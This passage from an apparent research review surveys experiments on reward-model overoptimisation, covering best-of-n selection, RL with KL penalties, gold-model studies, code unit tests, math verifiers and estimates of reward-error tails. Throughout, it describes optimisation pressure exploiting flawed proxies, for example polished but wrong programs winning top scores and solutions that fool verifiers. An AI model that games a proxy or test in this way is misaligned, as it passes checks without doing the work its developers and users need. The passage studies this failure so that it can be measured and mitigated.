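Larger proxies gave higher peak gold scores. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size, and β fell as size increased. For reinforcement learning, a single α fitted every size, so only β varied. Training on more comparisons also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were hardly better than chance. Four passes over the same comparisons did no better than one, but four times as many comparisons did much better. A 6-billion-parameter model writing the answers gained less from selection than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence.

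### What the KL penalty did

Reinforcement learning took far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak gold score and to decline from it. Its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. When Gao and colleagues plotted gold score against proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the scores and reached a higher peak gold score. They conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods optimise.

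Gao and colleagues also trained models under KL penalties of different strengths. At the same divergence, penalised and unpenalised models had the same gold score, so the penalty didn't steer training towards better answers. It only made the model stop moving away from its starting point sooner, much like ending the training early. The penalised models had higher proxy scores at a given divergence, so their proxy scores overstated the gold score by more. The researchers warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

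Stopping early helps if the developer knows where to stop. In this experiment the gold model's scores show where the peak is, but a developer who has only the proxy can't see it and has to guess how strong to make the penalty.

### Reading the coefficients as Goodhart effects

Gao and colleagues interpret the initial slope as a sign of regressional Goodhart and the later decline as mostly extremal. The bell-curve example with equal variances illustrates the regressional effect. The top score divided by d is 1.87 at n = 100 and 1.91 at n = 60,000, while the winner's true value divided by d is 0.93 and 0.95. The top score and the true value are both nearly linear in d, and noise accounts for the difference in slope. The proxy score in the experiment also rose roughly in proportion to d, so Gao and colleagues take the difference between its slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

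Normal noise alone would give a β of about zero. They attribute most of the decline to extremal Goodhart, and on this reading the fall in β with proxy size means that larger proxies are more robust. (Causal effects would look like regressional ones here, they say.)

The reading is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it. Gao and colleagues write only that they expect extremal effects to be the main cause of the decline. The regressional part has a further problem, because a straight line fit the best-of-n proxy scores poorly, so the gap between the slopes depends on where one measures it.

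### Whether a curve can identify its cause

Best-of-n depends on the scorer only through the calibration curve. Heavy-tailed noise on every answer can produce the same calibration curve as a proxy that overrates rambling answers, and when it does, no measurement of V(n) can distinguish the two.

In the Student-t example, the winner's accuracy rose as the number of candidates increased to 11, then fell. Fitting d(α − βd) to the gains gives a positive β, which would count as extremal Goodhart, although the cause is regressional. In several of Gui and colleagues' simulated settings, independent Student-t noise made true value rise and then fall. In several others, normal noise that was largest for the worst answers had the same effect.

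A β of zero doesn't rule out an extremal defect, because a defect confined to the top ten-millionth of the ranks would hardly show at n = 60,000.

A curve can still rule out some causes. If the error is independent of true value, selected answers are never worse on average than unselected ones, so if a curve falls below the base model's level, the error must depend on true value. The fitted formula does eventually fall below that level, and Gao and colleagues describe an unbounded loss in the limit, but that is an extrapolation far beyond the 10 nats they tested.

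Finding the cause requires looking at the answers themselves. With a gold model this takes little extra work, since every candidate already has both scores. Researchers can plot the error against the gold score to see whether the two are independent, and read the answers with the largest errors to see whether they have anything in common.

### Why true value fell although the scores look light-tailed

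The decline seems to conflict with the theory of light-tailed noise. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found roughly normal scores, for one model on text that a chat model had written and for the other on random tokens. If the errors are also normal, and independent of true value, more selection should keep helping. Gao and colleagues prove a formula for this case that assumes the true value is normal too, but Gui and colleagues show that independent normal or Laplace error never causes a decline, whatever the distribution of true value.

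Kwa and colleagues think that the error depends on true value. Answers with high errors may have features that the proxy rewards and the true objective penalises. They call for more research on why such answers are bad and suggest looking for reward models whose errors are unrelated to human preferences. But only some kinds of dependence would explain a rise followed by a decline. This pattern could occur if scores were noisier for the worst answers, but not if value and error were jointly normal.

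The alternatives they list are that the open reward models have heavy tails that a better search would find, or that only OpenAI's models have heavy-tailed errors. The second is fairly easy to check in the gold-model design, where the error is the difference between two models' scores. If both scores have light tails in both directions, so does their difference. Anyone with the original models could plot both sets of scores to check their tails.

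Another possibility, which they don't list, is that overoptimisation occurs before selection becomes extreme. They write that independent, light-tailed error prevents overoptimisation, but their theorems describe only the limit of extreme selection. Suppose again that half of the answers are right (worth 1) and half are wrong (worth 0). The scorer gives 90% of answers their exact value and adds normal noise with standard deviation 3 to the other 10%, chosen at random. This error is independent of value and has a light tail. With six candidates, the top-scoring answer is right 89% of the time. With 100 candidates, it is right only 63% of the time, because the pool now contains about ten noisy scores and the highest of them usually wins. With still more candidates, accuracy recovers as the theorems predict, reaching 70% with 1,000 and 81% with a million.

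A scorer that is accurate on most answers and occasionally very wrong can thus produce a rise and a long fall without heavy tails or dependence. But the example recovers after about 100 candidates, while the single-peaked formula still fit the data at 60,000. To match the data, the large errors would have to be much rarer than one in ten.

### Later experiments with the same design

Khalaf and colleagues, using other models, also found proxies whose selected answers first improved and then got worse. Their gold model was AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences. They trained proxies with only 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, in some runs adding 25% label noise to imitate disagreement among annotators, and used 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. They add that if a proxy conflicts with the gold score throughout, it is best not to select at all.

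A proxy's own scores are of little help in deciding which proxy to trust. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three proxies on 1,000 prompts with up to 405 candidates each. All three gave their winners higher scores as the number of candidates grew. The standard reward model gave the highest scores of the three, but its winners had the lowest gold scores.

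Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much additional data helps, which the 2022 experiment had not established. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They varied the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n reached for any n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a + b√(ln M) fit this peak with an R² of 0.992, and a plain logarithm fit nearly as well, at 0.990. Repeating the gain from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would take about 1.2 billion comparisons by the square-root formula and 150 million by the plain logarithm. Under either formula, collecting more comparisons of the same kind soon becomes a very expensive way to improve selection.

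They also derive a bound. If the true values of different answers are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, and K is the KL budget, no method can gain more than

σ√(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They conclude that the budget should grow with the logarithm of pM. For 300,000 comparisons the two terms are equal at 13.3 nats if p is 1 and at 6.4 nats if p is 0.001. Nobody knows p for a real set of prompts, so this is a rule for adjusting a budget as data accumulates and doesn't supply the budget itself. Nor does the bound explain overoptimisation. The ideal proxy in the proof gives each answer its expected true value in light of the comparisons, and selecting harder on such a proxy never hurts.

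Another way to use more data is to collect it in rounds, training a new proxy on the current model's answers each time. The reinforcement learning formula gives a prediction for this. If the coefficients stay the same and k rounds each cover a distance d/k, the total is

V = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

so the rounds add βd ln k. They reduce only the loss that β describes, and regressional loss remains. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) tried this with a gold model and found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but that the improvements began to level off after three. A logarithm also slows down, though it never stops: going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, and going from three to four adds 0.29βd.

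*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studied training rather than selection, with judges that compare two stories and name the better one. Judges that wrote out their reasoning first agreed more often with the gold model on a fixed test set than judges that answered directly. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, the direct ones produced the better writer in seven of eight matched settings, according to the gold model. The two kinds of judge had also been trained differently, so the reasoning may not explain the difference. In a separate comparison, a judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better writer than a later version of itself with 82.3%. Accuracy on a fixed test set was therefore not enough to pick the better judge. The weakest of five divergence penalties gave the highest gold rating, but the divergences were small, about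 1 nat at most, so this doesn't show that a weak penalty is safe at larger divergences.

In August 2026, *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* extended the design to selection under a learned safety constraint. One model removes the candidates it classifies as unsafe, a reward model selects from the rest, and other models stand in for true safety and quality. With one reward model, larger pools more often produced a winner that had passed the filter but that the stand-in judge rated unsafe. With a different reward model, using the same candidates and filter, this happened less often as the pool grew. The direction of the effect depended on how the reward model ranked unsafe candidates that passed the filter against acceptable answers.

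### What a gold model cannot show about people

A gold model measures how well one model imitates another. Gao and colleagues point out that people's labels can also differ from what people want, a second source of overoptimisation that their experiment leaves out. As an example, they cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball.

The experiment can also miss errors that the two models share, which are likely when both come from the same family. Suppose the proxy's score is the sum of what people value, a bias it shares with the gold model, and noise of its own. If all three are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the highest-scoring of 100 answers has an average proxy score of 4.3. Its gold score averages 2.9, so the experimenter concludes that two thirds of the gain is real, but the part that people value averages only 1.4, or one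 third.

The gold model may also become unreliable in the same places as the proxy. Raychev and colleagues' gold model agreed with 79% of the preferences they inferred from Reddit votes on human-written stories, but nobody measured its agreement with people on the stories that the trained models wrote. In one setting, 94% of a trained model's stories at its peak gold rating began with the same line. A different large model compared the peak outputs in two settings and preferred those from the direct judges in 42 of 80 cases, which is close to chance. Raychev and colleagues therefore limit their main result to the gold model they used.

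A riddle from the 2022 experiment, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", illustrates the problem. With ten candidates, the winning answer was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 30,000 candidates, the winner was an answer about potholes as a structural weakness in the road, which the gold model scored at 0.55.

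## Experiments with checkable answers in mathematics and code

If three German Shepherds each eat 5 kilograms of dog food a day and two bulldogs each eat 3 kilograms, they need 147 kilograms a week. A short program can check whether an answer to this school problem ends in 147, so the experimenter needs no gold model. The true value V is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so average true value is accuracy, and the calibration curve is the share of right answers at each rank of the score. If accuracy falls as n grows, selection is making the answers worse, whereas in a gold-model experiment the fall could come from a quirk of the gold model.

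The checks are imperfect. They accept some answers that reach the right number through bad reasoning, and they reject some right answers because the checking program can't read the format. Right-or-wrong marking also treats all wrong answers as equally bad, so these experiments can't show the rare disasters that worried the theorists.

### Early evidence from school mathematics and code

The dog food problem comes from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 school math problems. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) released the set in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, along with a method for solving the problems. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a GPT-3 model, marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model, the verifier, to predict which solutions were right. When both models had 6 billion parameters, picking the solution the verifier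 scored highest out of 100 did slightly better than a single answer from a fine-tuned model about 30 times larger. Accuracy rose as the number of candidates increased to 400, then began to fall.

Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a longer search eventually finds "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier". This could be regressional or extremal Goodhart in Manheim and Garrabrant's terms. It isn't adversarial Goodhart, because the model writing the solutions was fixed and had no goal of fooling anyone.

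For code, the usual check is a set of unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the outputs with the correct ones. A developer can keep sampling programs until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan measured how well this works when the tests are incomplete in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They used two sets of Python exercises, HumanEval and MBPP, for which other researchers later wrote much more thorough tests. The original tests served as the proxy and the thorough ones as the truth. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also rounded them down to whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

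Such false positives put a ceiling on accuracy. Let r be the share of a model's attempts at a task that are right, and f the share of its wrong attempts that pass anyway. If every right program passes, the share of passing programs that are right is

r / (r + (1 − r) × f)

The formula doesn't include the number of attempts. More attempts raise the chance that some program passes, but not the chance that a passing program is correct.

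Stroebl and colleagues report that Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, finds about 58% of HumanEval tasks easy (a single attempt is correct with probability r = 0.87) and 42% hard (r = 0.13). A quarter of its wrong programs pass the tests. Repeated attempts can therefore raise its accuracy to at most 96% on the easy tasks and 37% on the hard ones, or 72% overall, compared with 56% for a single attempt. Even with unlimited attempts, it cannot match a stronger model that gets 80% right on the first.

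Accuracy rises toward this ceiling and never falls. A pass-or-fail score has only two levels, so the calibration curve steps up once and has no extreme scores to select. Resampling does harm only if a wrong program is worse than no program. In the example, a program that passes on the first attempt is wrong 16% of the time, but one that first passes on the third is wrong 58% of the time, because by then most of the tasks still open are hard ones. If a wrong program does as much harm as a right one does good, it is best to give up after two attempts, and if it does ten times as much harm, it is best not to start. With real samples and a harm-to-benefit ratio of four, Stroebl and colleagues found that five attempts or fewer were best for all four models they plotted, even if computing was free. At lower ratios the best number varied a lot between models, and they could not explain why.

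They also found that the share of passing programs that were wrong rose almost linearly as the model's single-attempt accuracy fell, so the same tests are a worse proxy for weaker models. Much of the error came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, more than a tenth of the passing programs were wrong.

Writing more tests helps only if the new tests catch different mistakes. *Verification Trap* (2026) studied coding tasks with a false premise, where a model writes the tests and a program picks among 64 candidate solutions. Using more than five tests did little to stop the program from choosing wrong solutions over right ones, according to the paper because the false premise had contaminated the tests too. Formal proofs are the best case, because a proof checker accepts no wrong proofs and so imposes no ceiling. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that most fields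 have no such checker and instead use a finite test suite or a reward model, which a wrong answer can still pass.

### Best-of-n with 8,192 candidates

Reward models give graded scores, so accuracy can fall as well as level off. Huang and colleagues tested for this with much larger pools than anyone needs in practice. They drew about 20,000 answers to each question from small open models, then repeatedly took a random 8,192 and picked the one a reward model scored highest. The questions came from GSM8K, a harder mathematics set (MATH), and the college mathematics and chemistry parts of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. The smallest of the four reward models, OASST, had 1.4 billion parameters. The table shows some of the results as changes in accuracy relative to a single answer from the base model.

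| Base model and task | OASST | Gemma-RM | Llama-RM | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, MATH | −20% | +47% | +133% | +102% |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | −12% | +22% | +58% | +64% |
| Phi-3-Mini, MATH | +3% | +15% | +42% | +22% |
| Phi-3-Mini, GSM8K | −6% | +4% | +12% | +13% |
| Llama-3-3B, GSM8K | −4% | +11% | +27% | +30% |

Nine of the 44 combinations in their tables ended below the base model, and all nine used OASST. The three that involved MMLU could be noise, since that test has only about 200 questions. On GSM8K, as n grew, selection by OASST first raised accuracy above the base model's and then lowered it.

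Results with OASST ended below the base model, which can't happen when errors are independent of true value. OASST's errors must therefore depend on correctness, with some wrong answers more likely than right ones to get the very highest scores. Independent heavy-tailed noise, the case with the neatest theorems, can't fully explain this result.

Each row of the table also compares scorers at the same n on the same pool of answers. The KL divergence from the base model is at most 8.0 nats in every column, yet on Mistral's MATH answers one scorer reduced the number of right answers by a fifth and another more than doubled it. A limit on KL divergence would not distinguish between these two scorers.

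The 35 positive results are weaker evidence than they look. They compare the end of the curve with its beginning, and a curve that rose and then lost half its gain would still count as positive. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports the peak as well. It tested OASST on answers from Llama-3.2-3B with up to 512 candidates:

- on GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and ended at 71.5%
- on MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, it went from 11.5% to 8.5%
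- on BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning problems, it went from 17.3% to 1.7%.

By the end of the last curve, nearly every answer OASST selected was wrong. OASST is an old, small reward model, but it did better on GSM8K than two newer reward models of similar size.

Huang and colleagues also give a reason to think that their tasks favor best-of-n: when answers are simply right or wrong, a well-tuned best-of-n is provably close to optimal. They expect different results if someone grades the proofs as well as the final answers.

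### Six failures in 65 pairings, all in code

Gui and colleagues tested their theory more broadly, using PPE, a public collection of model answers that other researchers had already marked right or wrong. PPE has about 500 questions for each of five tasks: mathematics, graduate-level science, general knowledge, Python programming (MBPP+) and following instructions. Each question has 32 answers, and the answers come from four base models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku. Thirteen reward models scored all the answers, giving 65 pairings of task and reward model.

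For each pairing, they compared the average accuracy of the four top-scoring answers out of 32 with that of all 32. The top four were at least as accurate as the full set in 59 pairings and less accurate in the other six, all of which were in Python programming. The table lists those six, and its second column shows how often the reward model scored a right program above a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%.

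| Reward model | Pairs ranked correctly | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |

Only Eurus-7B showed a rise followed by a fall that passed the statistical test, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 10.0 points for the fall. The fall for Skywork-Llama-8B could be chance. The other four did best with a single candidate, so any selection made the programs worse on average. The right-hand half of such a curve looks like overoptimization when plotted alone, but a developer who tuned n would choose n = 1 and not use the scorer.

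These four ranked wrong programs above right ones more often than not, so they were never useful measures of correctness. They therefore don't fit the usual account of Goodhart's law, in which a good measure breaks down under pressure, and they don't meet Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. The theory also allows for a more insidious kind of scorer, which ranks well overall and fails only among the very highest scores. None of the 65 pairings was clearly of that kind, though 32 candidates are too few to test extremely high scores.

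Nemotron-340B failed despite being by far the largest of the thirteen reward models. The choice of base model mattered more than size. Among programs written by Llama-3-8B, the eighth that Eurus-7B scored highest were 13.0 points more accurate than average, but among programs written by Claude 3 Haiku, the top eighth were 12.7 points less accurate. The loss by n = 32 was 1.1 points with Llama-3-8B and 17.8 with Claude 3 Haiku. The other five failing reward models also helped with some base models and hurt with others. An n that is safe for a given reward model and task can therefore become unsafe if the base model changes.

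Gui and colleagues also compared the wrong programs that got top scores with other wrong programs. The top-scoring ones were about 13% longer, and they more often ran without syntax errors, defined the requested function, and came with documentation and an explanation. These reward models seem to have rewarded polish, as one would expect of models trained on human preferences, since few people run the answers they compare. The comparison is only descriptive, because nobody tested whether polishing a wrong program raised its score.

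### Hiding the question from the reward model

In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues controlled the reward models' input. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem and each GSM8K test problem, and four reward models scored them. When the reward models received the question along with the answer, none of the eight curves, one per reward model on each benchmark, had a statistically supported fall, and the largest dip was 0.7 points. On GSM8K the curves peaked at 12 to 24 candidates, so most of the 256 answers wasted computation but did no harm.

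The reward models then scored the answers without the question. With Tulu-3 8B, accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at n = 4 instead of n = 64, then fell by 6.0 points by n = 256. The answers it scored in the top 1% went from 5.4 points more accurate than average to 3.1 points less accurate. The answers were the same, so the change must come from the scoring.

Most of the failure seems to come from the odd layout of the conversation, which was presumably absent from Tulu-3 8B's training. Removing the question had put the answer where the user's message normally goes. When the researchers kept the normal layout and replaced the question with "[Question omitted]", the peak was at n = 96 and the fall of 0.8 points was within the noise. With a question from another problem in its place, the peak moved to n = 16, and the fall was again within the noise. These controls don't support the explanation that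 a reward model without the question can only judge appearances and that selection exploits this. If the layout is the main cause, this is about as clear a case of extremal Goodhart as the literature offers, except that the experimenters, rather than selection, exposed the scorer to unfamiliar inputs.

The marking may also have contributed. The checking program looked for a final answer in a box, which is the convention for MATH solutions. In the failing condition, answers in the top 1% of scores were 2.6 percentage points less likely than the rest to contain a box. That is close to the 3.1-point deficit in accuracy, so some answers may have been marked wrong only because they lacked a box.

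With the question masked, Tulu-3 8B still ranked 70% of pairs correctly, compared with 74% with the question visible. For the best of the four reward models, a Skywork model with 4 billion parameters, the figures were 79% and 81%, and its accuracy was still highest at n = 256. A worked solution evidently contains many clues to whether it is correct, and these reward models rely on those clues far more than on matching the answer to the question.

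### Predicting which scorers will fail

To compare ways of predicting whether a scorer will fail, Gui and colleagues split the questions for each of the 65 pairings in half. They used one half to compute the predictors and choose a limit on n, and the other to test whether the limit improved accuracy. They then swapped the halves, for a total of 130 trials. The limit clearly helped in nine of them, eight in Python programming and one in science.

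The first predictor was tail calibration, the accuracy of the top-scoring eighth of answers relative to the average. When one of the nine cases was paired at random with one of the other trials, tail calibration rated the case from the nine as riskier 98.3% of the time. The figure for ordinary ranking accuracy over all answers was 97.2%, a difference well within the uncertainty. The third predictor, the spread of the highest scores, requires no marked answers. Its figure was 35.5%, which is no better than guessing.

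Ranking accuracy did so well because all six failing reward models were close to guessing or worse, and any sensible test would have flagged them. The result therefore doesn't contradict the theory, in which average measures can miss a defect at the top of the score range. One simulated scorer failed despite ranking 83% of pairs correctly. If real scorers like it turn up, ranking accuracy will miss them and tail calibration might catch them, but nine cases from two tasks are too few to show which predictor is better.

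The failure of the third predictor matters more in practice, because it means a developer can't screen a reward model by its scores alone. A wide spread of high scores can mean that the scorer makes large errors or that some answers really are much better, and the developer needs answers marked for correctness to tell which.

The two good predictors are of little use for estimating how much a limit will improve accuracy. Across all the trials, their rank correlation with the improvement was only about 0.25.

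### How far the tested range reaches

The best number of candidates, n, differs greatly between scorers. The table gives examples, with the largest n the researchers tried and the upper bound on the KL divergence at the best n.

| Scorer and task | Best n | KL at best n | Largest n tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starling-7B, Python | 1 | 0 nats | 32 |
| Eurus-7B, Python | 2 | 0.19 nats | 32 |
| Tulu-3 8B, MATH-500 without the question | 4 | 0.64 nats | 256 |
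| Skywork 4B, MATH-500 | 256 | 4.5 nats | 256 |
| The 2021 verifier, GSM8K | about 400 | 5.0 nats | 3,200 |

A KL budget of 2 nats would have been far too loose for the first three and would have kept the last two from reaching their full gain. Setting a budget requires knowing the scorer, and anyone who has marked enough answers to know it can choose n directly.

For the Skywork model, the best n is the largest one tried. Other work from 2026 has the same limitation. *FineVerify* (2026) scores document-search agents by checking their answers against small sub-questions. Its accuracy rose from 49.5% with one attempt to 70.0% with 16 and was still rising, while the methods it was compared with had levelled off or slowed. *Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses the model's own confidence to select programming and science answers from up to 128 candidates. *Tail Competition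 Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* found that as n grew, accuracy fell on some datasets and rose steadily on others.

Small pools are realistic, since few developers pay for thousands of answers to each question, but they reveal little about rare failures. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong but gets a top score, selecting from a pool of 32 lowers accuracy by at most about 3 points, which is easy to miss in a test with 500 questions. Selecting from a pool of 8,192 would lower accuracy to nearly zero. Gui and colleagues therefore claim nothing about how their 59 unproblematic pairings would behave with pools larger than 32.

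The experiments with larger pools used small base models from 2024 or earlier. A stronger base model writes fewer wrong answers, which should help, but those it does write may be harder to spot. No study in this group measured which effect matters more at large n.

An experiment can easily miss a Goodhart effect by testing too few candidates. In the oldest experiment, Cobbe and colleagues would have reported that accuracy kept improving as the verifier chose from more candidates if they had stopped at 256, as the MATH-500 experiment did.

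## Measurements of error tails in real reward models

The theorems about noisy selection depend on the tail of the error, which is the score minus the true value, but most published measurements are of the tail of the score. Anyone with a reward model and some computing time can measure the scores, but measuring the error's tail also requires finding the true value of the answers with the most extreme scores.

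Two versions of the earlier trading agent show that the scores and the error can have different tails. In the first, a reward model reads the record of each run and scores it from 0 to 10. The scores have an upper limit, so their tail is light. But losses, in thousands of dollars, still have the 1/t² tail, so the error is heavy-tailed. For example, a run that loses $1 billion and scores 7 has an error of about a million. In the second version, the scores are heavy-tailed, but the error is zero because the score is the firm's profit, which is what the firm wants.

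Kwa and colleagues treat light-tailed scores as a strong indication that the error is light-tailed too. They acknowledge that a heavy-tailed value and a heavy-tailed error could cancel out, but consider this unusual. It happens in the first trading example, and could happen wherever outcomes with very unequal stakes get bounded scores. Their inference is sound for answers that are simply right or wrong, because score and error then differ by at most 1. Light-tailed scores also rule out the construction in Theorem 1, which can exceed every target with almost no divergence only if the score is heavy-tailed. But we can't tell from light-tailed scores whether good or bad answers get the top scores, and the spread of high scores failed to predict this in Gui and colleagues' trials.

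### Quantile plots and the Hill estimator

A quantile plot compares a sample with a reference distribution. The researcher sorts the scores and plots each one against the value expected at the same rank in a sample from the reference distribution. If the two distributions have the same shape, the points form a straight line. With a normal reference, an upward bend at the right-hand end means the tail is heavier than normal. An exponential tail also bends upwards on this plot, although it is classed as light, so a second plot uses an exponential reference. On that plot, a heavy tail bends upwards and a normal tail bends downwards.

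The evidence for a heavy tail comes from the few highest values, which are also the noisiest. In a sample of any size from an exponential distribution with mean 1, the gap between the two highest values averages 1 but exceeds 3 about one time in 20. A single outlier can therefore look like the start of a heavy tail.

The Hill estimator turns the k highest scores into a number. With x₁ as the highest score, x₂ as the next, and so on, it is

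H = (1/k) × Σ ln( xᵢ / xₖ₊₁ )

with the sum running from i = 1 to k. For a power-law tail 1/t^a, H settles at 1/a. For thinner tails it drifts towards zero as the researcher restricts it to rarer scores. The drift is slow, as the expected values in this table show.

| Tail | H from the top 1% | H from the top 0.01% | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0 |
| Exponential | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0 |
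| e^(−√t) | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1/t⁵ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1/t² | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

At the top 1%, an exponential tail and a 1/t⁵ tail are nearly indistinguishable. They differ more at the top 0.01%, but a sample of 30,000 has only three scores there. With k = 3, the standard error of H (roughly H/√k) is about 0.1, as large as the difference in H between the two tails. Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) warn in *Best-of-Tails* that the estimator can be very noisy with fewer than 50 samples.

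Two other problems remain even with unlimited data. H converges to zero for the e^(−√t) tail, which is heavy enough for Theorem 1, so an H near zero doesn't establish a light tail. H also depends on ratios of scores, but the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary. Adding 5 to every score in the normal row lowers the first entry from 0.13 to 0.04.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows that a small sample can give misleading estimates of the tail index, the quantity H estimates for power laws. Zhou estimated the index by fitting a standard family of tail curves to the highest 5% of toxicity scores. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a language model's inputs seemed to raise the index from 0.69 to 0.97. With 30,000 prompts, the index was 0.907 without noise and 0.916 with it. The pilot had only 100 scores in the top 5%, yet a standard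 goodness-of-fit test accepted all of its fitted curves. By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.10 between two tail indices near zero takes at least 31,400 prompts per condition, and detecting 0.05 takes 125,600.

### Two reward models measured in 2024

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter OpenAssistant model built on Pythia and the larger Starling 7B-alpha. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. They also used Starling to score 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens, each generated by Llama 2 7B-chat from five random tokens.

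The Pythia model's scores on random tokens looked roughly normal. So did Starling's scores on the model-written texts, where the exponential plot bent downwards and the Hill estimate never settled. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous. They were heavier-tailed than a normal distribution, the exponential plot had an outlier, and the Hill estimate was about 0.20 in the upper range but fluctuated lower down. These results are consistent with a light tail, as Kwa and colleagues say, but the table shows that a 1/t⁵ tail would also give a Hill estimate of about 0.20.

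They give more weight to the model-written texts, since nobody uses a random token generator as a base model. That is reasonable, but those texts didn't answer ordinary requests, and they were limited to 133 tokens, which excludes the standard example of extremal failure, a 3,000-word ramble.

Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so Kwa and colleagues also ran an automated search for token strings with high scores. The best string it found was so improbable under the chat model that a policy returning it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from that model, and the average score would rise by less than 0.03. Returning it once in 10,000 answers would lower the divergence to 0.13 nats, but the string would then have to score about 10,000 above average to raise the mean by 1, and it scored only 2 or 3 above. They note that the search covered a tiny part of more than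 10^2000 possible sequences, so a better string may exist.

### Right and wrong answers measured separately

When a program can check the answers, separating the scores of right and wrong answers comes close to measuring the error directly. Huang and colleagues did this for one GSM8K problem, with about 20,000 answers from Gemma-2-2B and four reward models. ArmoRM, the best of the four, gave its highest score to a right answer, so best-of-n with a large enough pool gets this one problem right, whatever the shape of either tail.

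Their weakest scorer, OASST, is an OpenAssistant reward model based on Pythia 1.4B, apparently the same one whose scores Kwa and colleagues found to be roughly normally distributed. Selecting outputs with it gave lower accuracy than the base model on several tasks. The two results don't conflict, because Kwa and colleagues scored random tokens, but a developer relying on their measurement would have been falsely reassured.

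Newer reward models look similar. *BEACON* (2025) reports that scores from a Nemotron reward model were roughly normal for both right and wrong answers, with different means and variances, and that a few questions had stray low scores. Low outliers hardly affect best-of-n, but the difference in variance could matter a lot, since best-of-n fails at large enough n if the wrong answers' scores have the wider spread. According to *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, how often a right answer outscores a wrong one determines only whether a second candidate helps.

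*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) shows 5,000 scores from Skywork-Reward-V2 for each of two unfinished solutions to a competition mathematics problem. The bulk of the scores was skewed, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. Zhang and colleagues also note that common open reward models often look roughly light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompt. But when they trained a model to exploit a Skywork reward model from 2025, the upper tail of its scores became heavier than that of a normal curve. The tail therefore depends on both the reward model and the model writing the answers, so a measurement on the base model's output may not hold for a retrained model.

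Language models that act as judges usually score on a fixed scale, so their scores can't have a heavy tail. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), two Qwen3 judges gave most solutions to research-level mathematics problems close to 10 out of 10, which leaves little to select on. (Hsu and colleagues call this pile-up near the maximum a "heavy tail", which is nearly the opposite of the usual meaning.) In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) found that a judge gave equal scores in 67% of pairs, and that using its scores to select the best of four answers achieved only 21% of the possible gain. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Best-of-n compares answers to a single prompt, so pooling scores across prompts can also misrepresent the tail. If the scores for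 each prompt are normally distributed but their spread differs between prompts, the pooled scores look heavier-tailed than those for any single prompt.

### Will future rewards have heavier tails?

None of these measurements covers rewards from agents' work in the world, such as profit or sales. Kwa and colleagues argue that such rewards may well have heavy-tailed error, because heavy tails are common in the real world, for example in financial returns.

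The argument gives reason to expect heavy-tailed scores, but not necessarily heavy-tailed error. If a firm wants profit and rewards profit, a rare, enormous score is a real success. The error comes from whatever the accounts miss, such as debts that fall due later, legal liability, or false profits from wrongly recorded trades. These can also be very large. As *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) explains, the outcome depends on whether the true goal or the error has the heavier tail.

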